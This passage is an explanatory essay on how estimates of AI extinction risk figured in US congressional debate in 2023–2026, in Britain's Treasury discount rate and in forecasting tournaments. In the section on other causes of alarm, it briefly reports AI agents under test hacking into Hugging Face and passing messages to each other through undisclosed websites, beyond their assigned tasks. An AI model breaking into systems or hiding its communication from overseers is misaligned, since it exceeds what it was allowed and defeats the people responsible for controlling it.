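Other statements described the risk in words rather than numbers. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called human extinction "the most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. Because this claim is conditional on developers going ahead too soon, it isn't necessarily higher than a p(doom) in the double digits. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described catastrophe as "a distinct possibility,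 not a remote one", but admitted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. Omaar (2023), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared the fear of AI catastrophe to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Asked for her p(doom), she told Miller it was in the range she would give to other hypothetical and unproven risks. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, made the most direct attack on estimating such risks, arguing that hypothetical AI threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and that Congress should first legislate against the harms AI already does.

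Bengio and Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, both recommended a rule that does not depend on anyone's p(doom). Developers of powerful AI would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or in Bengio's version before fully training it, much as drug companies must do for medicines. A regulator would still need numbers later, to decide how safe is safe enough. But the evidence would be about a particular system, and the developer would have to produce it.

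The forum's official texts don't mention the 30-second round. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms", but the prepared text doesn't include the question about p(doom). The four points of agreement that Schumer (2023) named in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* include guardrails against a race to the bottom and federal support for alignment research, but no probability. The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, later credited the forums and their more than 150 experts with informing the group's policy work. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less worried than he had expected, so the answers may have calmed him, if they influenced him at all.

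### Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent at the Capitol

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quoted that figure in the Capitol on 29 April 2026 and asked a panel of researchers whether Hinton was exaggerating.

Some coverage describes the event as a hearing of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), an article written by an AI system, describes committee members pressing witnesses who "testified". Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) instead describes a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes that Sanders convened himself. Semafor's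 *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) also presents it as his event, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised him for including scientists from China. A committee hearing normally allows members of both parties to question the witnesses, so a reader of the AI-written article would think that the figures had been open to such questioning.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered first. According to the transcript of *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he said that people like Hinton were "sugar coating it", and that the risk was "likely to be a lot higher than 20%" if AI development were completely unregulated. He based this on a paper he and colleagues had recently published at NeurIPS. He did not name it, but his group's work at that conference includes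 a model of how often a weaker AI system can successfully supervise a stronger one. Such a model can give a probability that supervision fails, under its assumptions, but it takes several more steps to get a probability that civilisation ends. On the panel, Tegmark argued for those steps by analogy, asking the audience to notice which species is in the cages at the Washington Zoo.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, put the risk higher still, at above 50 per cent "if we don't do anything". He added that Hinton believes it is nearer 50 per cent but gives a lower figure out of respect for other experts' views. If so, the 10 to 20 per cent that Sanders quoted combines Hinton's own judgement with his impression of what other experts think. Krueger also told the audience that surveys show most AI experts see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally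 bad. In the large 2023 survey, a majority gave that answer for only one of four wordings of the question, by a margin of about one percentage point.

Both answers could be consistent with Hinton's estimate. Tegmark was talking about the end of "civilization as we know it", which people could survive, and both he and Krueger assumed that governments would do nothing. Someone who expects governments to act could agree with them and still give 10 to 20 per cent overall. But Sanders's question used Hinton's range as the starting point, so the natural answer was to say whether the true number was higher or lower. Because the panelists were already worried, they only moved up from that range. The 2023 forum, by contrast, had included people who said zero, as well as Ng, whose estimate was 1 in 10 million.

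The two guests from China focused less on percentages. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, agreed that the danger was real and said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, was asked instead about international cooperation, and said it had been weak partly because the risks were highly uncertain. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated.

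The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI, were unimpressed by the panel and devoted an episode to it, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026).

### September 2026

The next estimate to reach Congress came from an Anthropic employee. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he personally put the probability at ">10 per cent within the next decade". Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) quotes both posts. Coxon's drew more than 110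 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Within two days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had demanded urgent action, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that Washington needed "to wake up and take this seriously". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

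President Donald Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that the warnings amounted to fear of data centres and of change, packaged in well-crafted tweets. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relays his remarks from Bloomberg, adds that he trusted competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with government to keep the risks down. Both men dismissed the subject as a whole rather than offering a lower probability than Hubinger's, so they had no figure of their own to defend.

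Sanders had meanwhile called a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated a recent break-in by AI agents. No AI company was on the programme. On 23 September Sanders unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of AI, according to his office's *Press Releases* page.

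On 30 September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces the talk. Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. He called the result "a recipe for disaster" but did not estimate the probability of disaster.

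This makes his figure easier to test than Hubinger's. By January 2029 people will be able to see whether AI companies have automated their research, though they may argue about borderline cases, and judge Kokotajlo's forecast accordingly. His recommendations also used measurable quantities. He wanted outside investigators to have more access to AI companies, and the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development to fall from roughly half to, for example, a tenth.

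### How the figures differ, and how they changed in the retelling

The figures that circulated in Congress and in the press around it look like rival answers to one question. Few of them are.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | 1 in 10 million | Human extinction through an AI takeover | 100 years | One hypothetical scenario |
| Hinton, as Sanders quoted him | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | None | None |
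| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| Tegmark, April 2026 | "A lot higher than 20%" | End of civilisation as we know it | None | AI stays completely unregulated |
| Krueger, April 2026 | Over 50% | Extinction or something similar | None | Nobody acts |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the vaguest outcome, which could fall well short of extinction. Hubinger's figure is the lowest of the middle group but the most alarming, because it refers to everyone dying within the next ten years.

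Journalists did not always report the details of these warnings accurately. Coxon was describing what other people believed, and he gave a deadline, "by the end of the decade", but no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability estimate, with a later deadline of "within the next decade". The two phrases sound alike, but the deadlines are more than six years apart if the first means the end of 2029. Solender combined the warnings into one, that AI could end humanity "in the next decade". The Korea Daily reported that Coxon had said developers believe AI could kill everyone within a decade. Both reports replaced the earlier deadline with the later one, which made Coxon's warning sound less urgent than it was.

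The opposite mistake, attaching Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline, would be worse. It would produce "10 per cent by 2030", which neither of them wrote. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would come to only about 3.4 per cent by the end of 2029. Hubinger may well think the risk is unevenly spread, but he does not say how in his post, so nobody else can convert his estimate to a 2030 deadline.

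CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out the time period. Read literally, "could" also makes the figure the probability that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the probability that it does. Most readers probably took it in the stronger sense. A legislator's office that wanted to use the figure would have had to read the post to find out what Hubinger had estimated, and would have found one sentence with no method behind it.

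### What Congress proposed

Most of the response in September consisted of proposals, at very different stages.

| Response | Who | Stage in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, with a new Department of AI | Sanders; Representative Greg Casar | Bill unveiled on 23 September |
| "Kill switch" that a human can activate in AI systems | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Bill introduced |
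| Rules for catastrophic AI risks | Cruz, with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | In drafting |
| Select committee on AI | Senator Ruben Gallego; Lieu | Proposed; House Democratic leader undecided |
| Special session on AI | Luna | Requested |
| Inquiry into the July break-in | Hawley | Formal request for details sent |
| Standards for independent auditors of AI products | State of California | Enacted |

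The only enacted measure in the table is a state law on who may audit AI products. The US House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use that time for a narrow bill on data centres, and many Democrats were already discussing AI as a task for 2027 if they won a majority.

None of the members Solender quotes cited Hubinger's 10 per cent, or any other probability, as a reason to act, and neither did Kelly, Cruz or Luna in the remarks Reuters reports. They spoke of urgency and of taking the matter seriously. Sanders is the exception among the prominent voices. He had quoted Hinton's range in April, but alongside a series of warnings from other scientists that contained no numbers.

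The proposals also have no obvious place for a probability. A ban on superintelligence or a kill switch would apply whether the chance of extinction was 2 per cent or 20, and a select committee would hold hearings either way. The 1936 flood control law, by contrast, made a calculation the condition for going ahead. An estimate of AI risk can persuade a member to support one of these bills, but it has no role after the member has decided.

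### Other causes of the alarm

The 10 per cent figure probably contributed little to the reaction, although the two came close together. Sanders announced his ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He had spoken about AI on the Senate floor in February (Congressional Record, 2026). He had also demanded a pause in a letter to AI companies, published by his office, that quoted their earlier promises to stop under certain conditions. Representative Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a subcommittee discussion on 16 April that "took a turn toward the existential" as members of both parties voiced their anxieties.

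The main alternative explanation is the break-in of July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington meeting lawmakers, and Trump was answering questions about AI controls, as Democracy Now! reported. Details were still emerging in the week of Coxon's post, when, Stan reports, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages to each other. Hawley's inquiry was about the break-in, Sanders's briefing was partly about it, and Kokotajlo used it throughout his testimony as an example of AI systems doing things they knew to be outside their assigned tasks. Legislators can act much more easily on an event that has already happened than on a probability, because the event has victims, documents and a company to question.

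Reuters also mentions that other safety researchers had quit AI companies over the risks. Each resignation made the next one look more like part of a pattern, whatever estimate of the risk the researcher gave.

The response to an estimate may depend more on the speaker's position than on the number. On the April panel, held in the Capitol at a senator's invitation, Krueger had said more than 50 per cent. Five months later, a figure of more than 10 per cent set off what Axios called an online panic. Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20 per cent and Amodei's of 25 per cent were already public by then. If the response had depended on the size of the number, the larger figures should have caused more alarm. The September estimate differed because it came from the head of a safety team, who had contradicted, or seemed to contradict, his own employer's reassuring image and had said that Anthropic still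 had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. People tend to believe a statement that seems to go against the speaker's own interests.

This comparison is imperfect, because the break-in happened between April and September and would have made any warning more credible. Not everyone agreed that the statement required a sacrifice, either. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marketing seems an unlikely motive for Coxon, who gave up his shares, and Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is a strange thing to tell future investors.

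Coxon's post, which Solender credits with starting the frenzy, contained no probability. This is perhaps the best evidence that the number was not essential. Hubinger's percentage then gave journalists a figure for their headlines and probably helped the story spread, but it is harder to find a proposal that would have been different without it.

The coming election affected how members responded. Democrats could blame Republican leaders for inaction and promise to act later, with little immediate political risk. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said that Republicans "should be ashamed", and Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio complained that even the industry wanted regulation and that Johnson did not care. Their concern may have been sincere, but the election gave them a reason to speak up in September that was unrelated to the odds of an AI catastrophe.

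Dismissals also had other causes. The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk. Michael said it had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other providers. An official in that position had reasons to belittle a warning from Anthropic's staff, whatever he thought of the evidence.

### An overdue alarm, or a hunch

The exact figure did not matter to those who thought the alarm overdue. Krueger had said in April that government had done essentially nothing in three years of clear warnings. Axios compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not yet know how to make it safe. On this view, nobody would wait for a better estimate before grounding the plane, and passengers would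 refuse to board even if the true chance were 1 per cent. Hubinger's rough number was therefore good enough to act on, and it was strange that similar numbers from Hinton and Amodei had caused so little reaction.

Safety engineers can estimate the risk of an aircraft failing by counting flights and crashes and by testing parts until they break, but no such record supports Hubinger's 10 per cent. Axios notes that inside an AI company a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while the public hears it as a measured failure rate. Anyone who would act at 10 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent has reason to ask whether the figure is a measurement or an expression of uncertainty. Shendruk's dismissal of such figures as hunches is harsh, but it describes how Hubinger's was made.

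This criticism only partly undermines the Boeing example. Even if the 10 per cent were a guess, passengers would trust the head of safety's admission that nobody can show the aircraft to be safe, because that person knows the aircraft. A senator can similarly set aside the percentage in Hubinger's post and ask Anthropic whether it has a plan for controlling superintelligence, a factual question the company can answer under oath. Russell and Bengio had pointed towards this approach in 2023, when they proposed requiring developers to demonstrate safety.

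The extreme claim made some listeners less likely to believe the rest of the message. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Yet the same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, which some of the most alarmed members also wanted. The lawmaker's reason was staff workload rather than extinction. Having the lawmaker's own staff learn the subject in depth "would be a waste" if a select committee could do the work for them.

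## The extinction risk inside Britain's discount rate

The AI bills in Washington made no use of a probability of catastrophe, but British spending decisions do. In 2003 the Treasury added 1 per cent a year for catastrophic risk to the formula that helps decide which railways, hospitals and flood defences are worth building, and few people outside economics know the figure exists.

The figure is part of the discount rate, the percentage by which officials mark down a cost or benefit for every year it lies in the future. At 3.5 per cent, the British rate until autumn 2026, £100 of benefit counts as £96.62 if it arrives next year and £35.63 if it arrives in 30 years. Departments must use the method in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026, for any proposal that involves significant public spending, and officials also use it to assess new regulations.

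### Where catastrophe enters the formula

The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + μg

Here r is the discount rate and δ is pure time preference, a society's impatience to have good things now. The Treasury put δ at 0.5 per cent. The term μg reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so that an extra pound will do them less good. The Treasury expected g, the growth in consumption per person, to be 2 per cent a year. It set μ at 1, which means that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

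Those values give a rate of 2.5 per cent. The Treasury then added 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk, a term labelled L. L is not part of the standard rule, and *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* (Freeman, Groom and Spackman, 2018) describes it as a feature of Treasury practice.

A chance of catastrophe works like a discount rate because it lowers the odds that anyone will receive a project's benefits. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an event that wipes out everything the project would deliver. The project then has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of ten) of still delivering after ten years, so £100 promised for year ten has an expected value of about £90. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate has almost exactly the same effect.

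### Stern's 0.1 per cent

The best-known use of this reasoning is in the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern argued that the welfare of future people matters as much as that of people alive now. The only good reason he saw for giving it less weight was that future people might never exist. He therefore set pure time preference at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance of human extinction.

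Stern chose the figure of 0.1 per cent a year by judgement, without a model or count. He calculated that it implied an almost 10 per cent chance that humanity would not last the century, and remarked that this seemed high. If the same risk had applied in the past, he noted, it would be remarkable that humans were still here. At that rate, a species has about one chance in seven of lasting 2,000 years. Modern weapons could make the present more dangerous than the past, but Stern did not use them to calculate his figure.

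The Treasury adopted Stern's ethical argument but not his estimate of extinction risk. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force until October, cites his view that pure time preference is indefensible when a policy causes large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials therefore had to repeat their calculation without δ, the rate of pure time preference. The discount rate in that second calculation still began at 3 per cent because it included L, which was ten times Stern's allowance for extinction.

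### What the Treasury's 1 per cent covers

Part of the difference is that the Treasury meant something much broader by catastrophe. The 2003 Green Book defined it as an event devastating enough to eliminate a project's returns, or to change them radically and unpredictably. Its examples were major wars, natural disasters and technical advances that make a project obsolete early. The Treasury admitted that such a risk was hard to quantify.

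The guidance of February 2026 was vaguer. It described L as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as disruption from a natural disaster unconnected with the project. L also included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. HM Treasury warned officials working on foreign aid that the probability of catastrophic risk can differ considerably between countries. That warning would make little sense if L were mainly the chance of human extinction.

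The same document cites published studies for pure time preference, μ and growth, but gives no source for its 1 per cent value of L. That value did not change for more than two decades. *Actuarial reflections on the Green Book*, a set of slides, cautions that the assumptions behind government appraisal may not yet reflect climate change.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned in December 2025, Freeman and Groom (2026) write that L combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". About one Briton in a hundred dies each year, so individual deaths alone could account for nearly all of the 1 per cent and leave almost nothing for catastrophes. In their technical annexes, Freeman and Groom conclude that the existing value of L overstated the risk of absolute societal collapse.

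### A benefit 100 years away

Taken literally, as the yearly chance of an event that ends everything, both figures imply a substantial risk over a century. The chance of surviving 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent, on Stern's figure and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 per cent, on the Treasury's. The table shows how each figure affects the present value of a £1 million benefit that arrives in 100 years, with the rest of the discount rate held at the Treasury's 2.5 per cent.

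| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance within 100 years | Present value of £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £85,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | £77,000 |
| 1% | 63% | £32,000 |

Replacing Stern's chance of catastrophe with the Treasury's cuts the present value by more than half. In practice the cut was somewhat smaller, because the Treasury lowered its discount rate to 3 per cent after year 30 and 2.5 per cent after year 75 to allow for uncertainty about the formula's values. On that schedule, the £1 million was worth about £51,000. If L fell in proportion to the discount rate, the implied chance of catastrophe within a century was about 58 per cent.

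Stern also assumed slower growth, so his full discount rate was about 1.4 per cent, which makes the same £1 million worth about £249,000. His rate is 2.1 percentage points below the Treasury's 3.5 per cent. The different allowances for catastrophe account for 0.9 points of that gap, more than either impatience or growth.

L affected health benefits most. The Treasury discounted them at only 1.5 per cent, reasoning that a year of life does not lose value as people get richer. L made up two-thirds of that rate. A year of healthy life gained 50 years from now counted for about half as much as one gained today. Without L, it would have counted for nearly 80 per cent as much.

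### A forecast, an ethical choice or a convention

Economists argued fiercely about Stern's 0.1 per cent, but mostly not about extinction. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the first models linking climate and the economy, objected in a 2007 review that Stern's discount rate did not match how people behave. Savers and investors expect much higher returns, and a government that ignores this could pass over investments that would leave future generations better off. Nordhaus imagined a flaw in the climate that would cut world consumption by 0.1 per cent every year from 2200, for ever. On Stern's assumptions, preventing it would justify giving up more than half of one year's world consumption now.

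In another review that year, Martin Weitzman of Harvard preferred 2 per cent for pure time preference, 2 per cent for growth and 2 for μ. Those values give a discount rate of 6 per cent, at which £1 million in 100 years is worth about £2,900 today. Weitzman still thought that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He thought the better argument for strong action was that warming could be disastrous, with a probability nobody knows, and that a very low discount rate was a poor substitute for making that argument directly.

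Stern's defenders reply that market returns cannot settle the matter, because interest rates show how living people trade off their own present and future, and the unborn take no part in that market. On similar ethical grounds, CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* recommends that the Treasury use a pure time preference of zero, because any higher value favours present generations over future ones.

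This is a good defence of zero, but it does not support 0.1 per cent. A government can give unborn people equal weight on ethical grounds, but Stern's 0.1 per cent was an answer to the question of how likely they are to be born, which is a factual question that ethics cannot settle.

The Treasury's L can also be defended as a convention. Freeman and Groom advise against taking the Ramsey rule too literally and call its precise form a "pragmatic simplification". On that view, if a discount rate of 3.5 per cent produces sensible decisions, it is a mistake to read one of its components as a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. This is probably closer to how officials used L. But the February guidance called the 1 per cent a "probability", and even a convention needs some reason to be 1 per cent rather than 0.2 per cent.

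### Same figure, new meaning

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1 per cent, but with "a very different conceptual justification". Their L is a premium for the risk that a project's benefits will arrive when people need them least. A new railway line, for example, probably carries most passengers when the economy is booming and an extra pound matters less. Their welfare model suggested a premium of about 0.5 per cent, their survey about 1 per cent, and financial markets 1.9 per cent.

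Scientists likewise kept the endpoints of the climate sensitivity range while changing what those endpoints meant. One per cent is a reasonable reading of the reviewers' evidence, but 0.7 or 1.3 would have been too, and 1 per cent may have been the easiest figure to agree on because it was already in use.

The reviewers treated disasters separately. A disaster that leaves survivors poorer lowers the discount rate, because an extra pound is worth more to them. With the reviewers' μ of 1.25, someone whose income has halved values an extra pound 2.4 times as much as before. A 1 per cent chance that everyone's income halves therefore raises the expected value of a future pound by about 1.4 per cent, while a 1 per cent chance of extinction lowers it by 1 per cent. The old L raised the discount rate both for extinction and for wars and natural disasters, which usually leave survivors.

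Freeman and Groom estimated that rare disasters should take half a percentage point off the rate. After also lowering expected growth and comparing the result with other evidence, such as government bond yields, they arrived at a rate of 2 per cent without L and 3 per cent with it. For projects that pay off most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparations, they recommended 1.5 per cent. Under their full schedules of rates, £1 million of benefit in 100 years would be worth about £78,000 today from an ordinary project and £339,000 from one that pays off most in a disaster.

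Neither version of L captures the benefit of making extinction less likely. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 per cent and a policy halved it, humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. The formula would leave out this improvement because it treats the risk as fixed. An analyst would have to count the improvement separately as a benefit of the policy, which would require an explicit estimate of the risk.

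The Treasury announced the cut to 3 per cent in September 2026 and confirmed it in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new rate matches the reviewers' total, but the government may not have accepted their explanation for each part of it.

### Why few people question it

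If the Treasury announced a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2126, journalists would ask what kind of catastrophe it meant and how it knew. The same risk, stated as 1 per cent a year, drew few such questions, partly because a yearly figure looks small and appears alongside technical terms for impatience and growth. Most officials did not need to see the 1 per cent, because the Treasury gave them a table of discount factors. They multiplied a benefit in year 30 by 0.3563. This is mechanical objectivity in Porter's sense, because an official could defend the result by pointing to the table, whatever the evidence for the numbers behind it.

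Public explanations of the rate tend to leave L out. Parashuraman, reporting the September cut for Reuters, wrote that discounting treats £100 today as worth more than a promise of £100 later, and did not mention catastrophe. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, the economist Matthew Taylor gave the other three parameters, pure time preference, growth and the falling value of extra consumption, as examples of what goes into the rate. His colleague Stuart Mealing, who sits on a committee that evaluates treatments for rare diseases, said that people outside economics often treat discounting as a "dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet".

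People do challenge the discount rate when it changes the price of something they already dispute. In September the Conservative MP Alex Burghart asked how the new rate would affect the total cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments had not changed and were still worth £101 million a year in today's money. Only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed. Cutting that rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent raises the present value of constant payments over 99 years by about 14 per cent. Neither Burghart nor the minister mentioned catastrophic risk in the exchange.

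L has no organised opponents, unlike the US Army Corps of Engineers' calculations, since nobody can point to a hospital that went unbuilt because of it. Critics of the discount rate also tend to judge the total, so an L that is too high can remain in place for years if another parameter is too low and the total looks reasonable.

Specialists eventually examined L, and the Treasury asked the 2026 reviewers whether it still made sense. Future reviews may look at it less closely. The government has promised one every five years, and Freeman and Groom recommend that these concentrate on growth. They also want officials to stop testing how their results change under different discount rates, arguing that a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view. That would make the rate simpler to apply, but a minister reading a business case would find it harder to see how much the result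 depended on the rate.

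## Forecasting tournaments and the dispute over what forecasts prove

The Treasury kept L at 1 per cent for two decades, and nobody could check it against events. Forecasting tournaments instead assume that a number deserves trust if the people behind it have been right before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on human extinction. One of the organisers was Philip Tetlock, whose 20-year study of forecasting produced the term "superforecaster".

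### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI or another threat to humanity. According to the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were to team up and write explanations that would change other people's minds. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts alone and discussed them within their own group before superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that draws on the results.

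The institute could not easily reward accuracy on long-range questions, because forecasters could not collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction in 2100. For these questions it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who best predicted the others' answers got the highest scores. The hope is that people who cannot know the answer will do best by working out what other careful people would conclude. The institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

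The tournament's designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022) that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk" because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
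|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither definition covers an outcome in which people survive but AI systems hold all the power, which the survey of AI researchers grouped with extinction.

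The experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ranking of dangers also depended on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

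Many participants then answered a follow-up survey that asked them to assume artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the experts.

The superforecasters gave AI priority despite their low estimate of its risk. When participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Their choices make sense if they thought AI risk was underfunded. Even a 0.38 per cent chance of losing nearly all of the roughly 8 billion people alive is equivalent to about 30 million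 expected deaths.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the best fifth, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent for superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for experts, though only five experts were in that group. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The lower estimates therefore may not show that better forecasters were less worried.

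The months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence methodically, and easier if they were looking for support for what they already thought, with little fear that events would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

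The tournament's format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some participants recalled that feedback from teammates could take more than a week and that written comment threads were poorly suited to such complicated questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and closer contact. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it, all of them experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the concerned participants, as did people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background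 material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for a million years.

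Even the drop from 25 to 20 per cent had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started taking notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4, so their forecasts had depended partly on what they expected governments to do.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The sceptics put a 90 per cent chance on AI that outperforms people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group put 88 per cent on it. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world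 usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 30 per cent, and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

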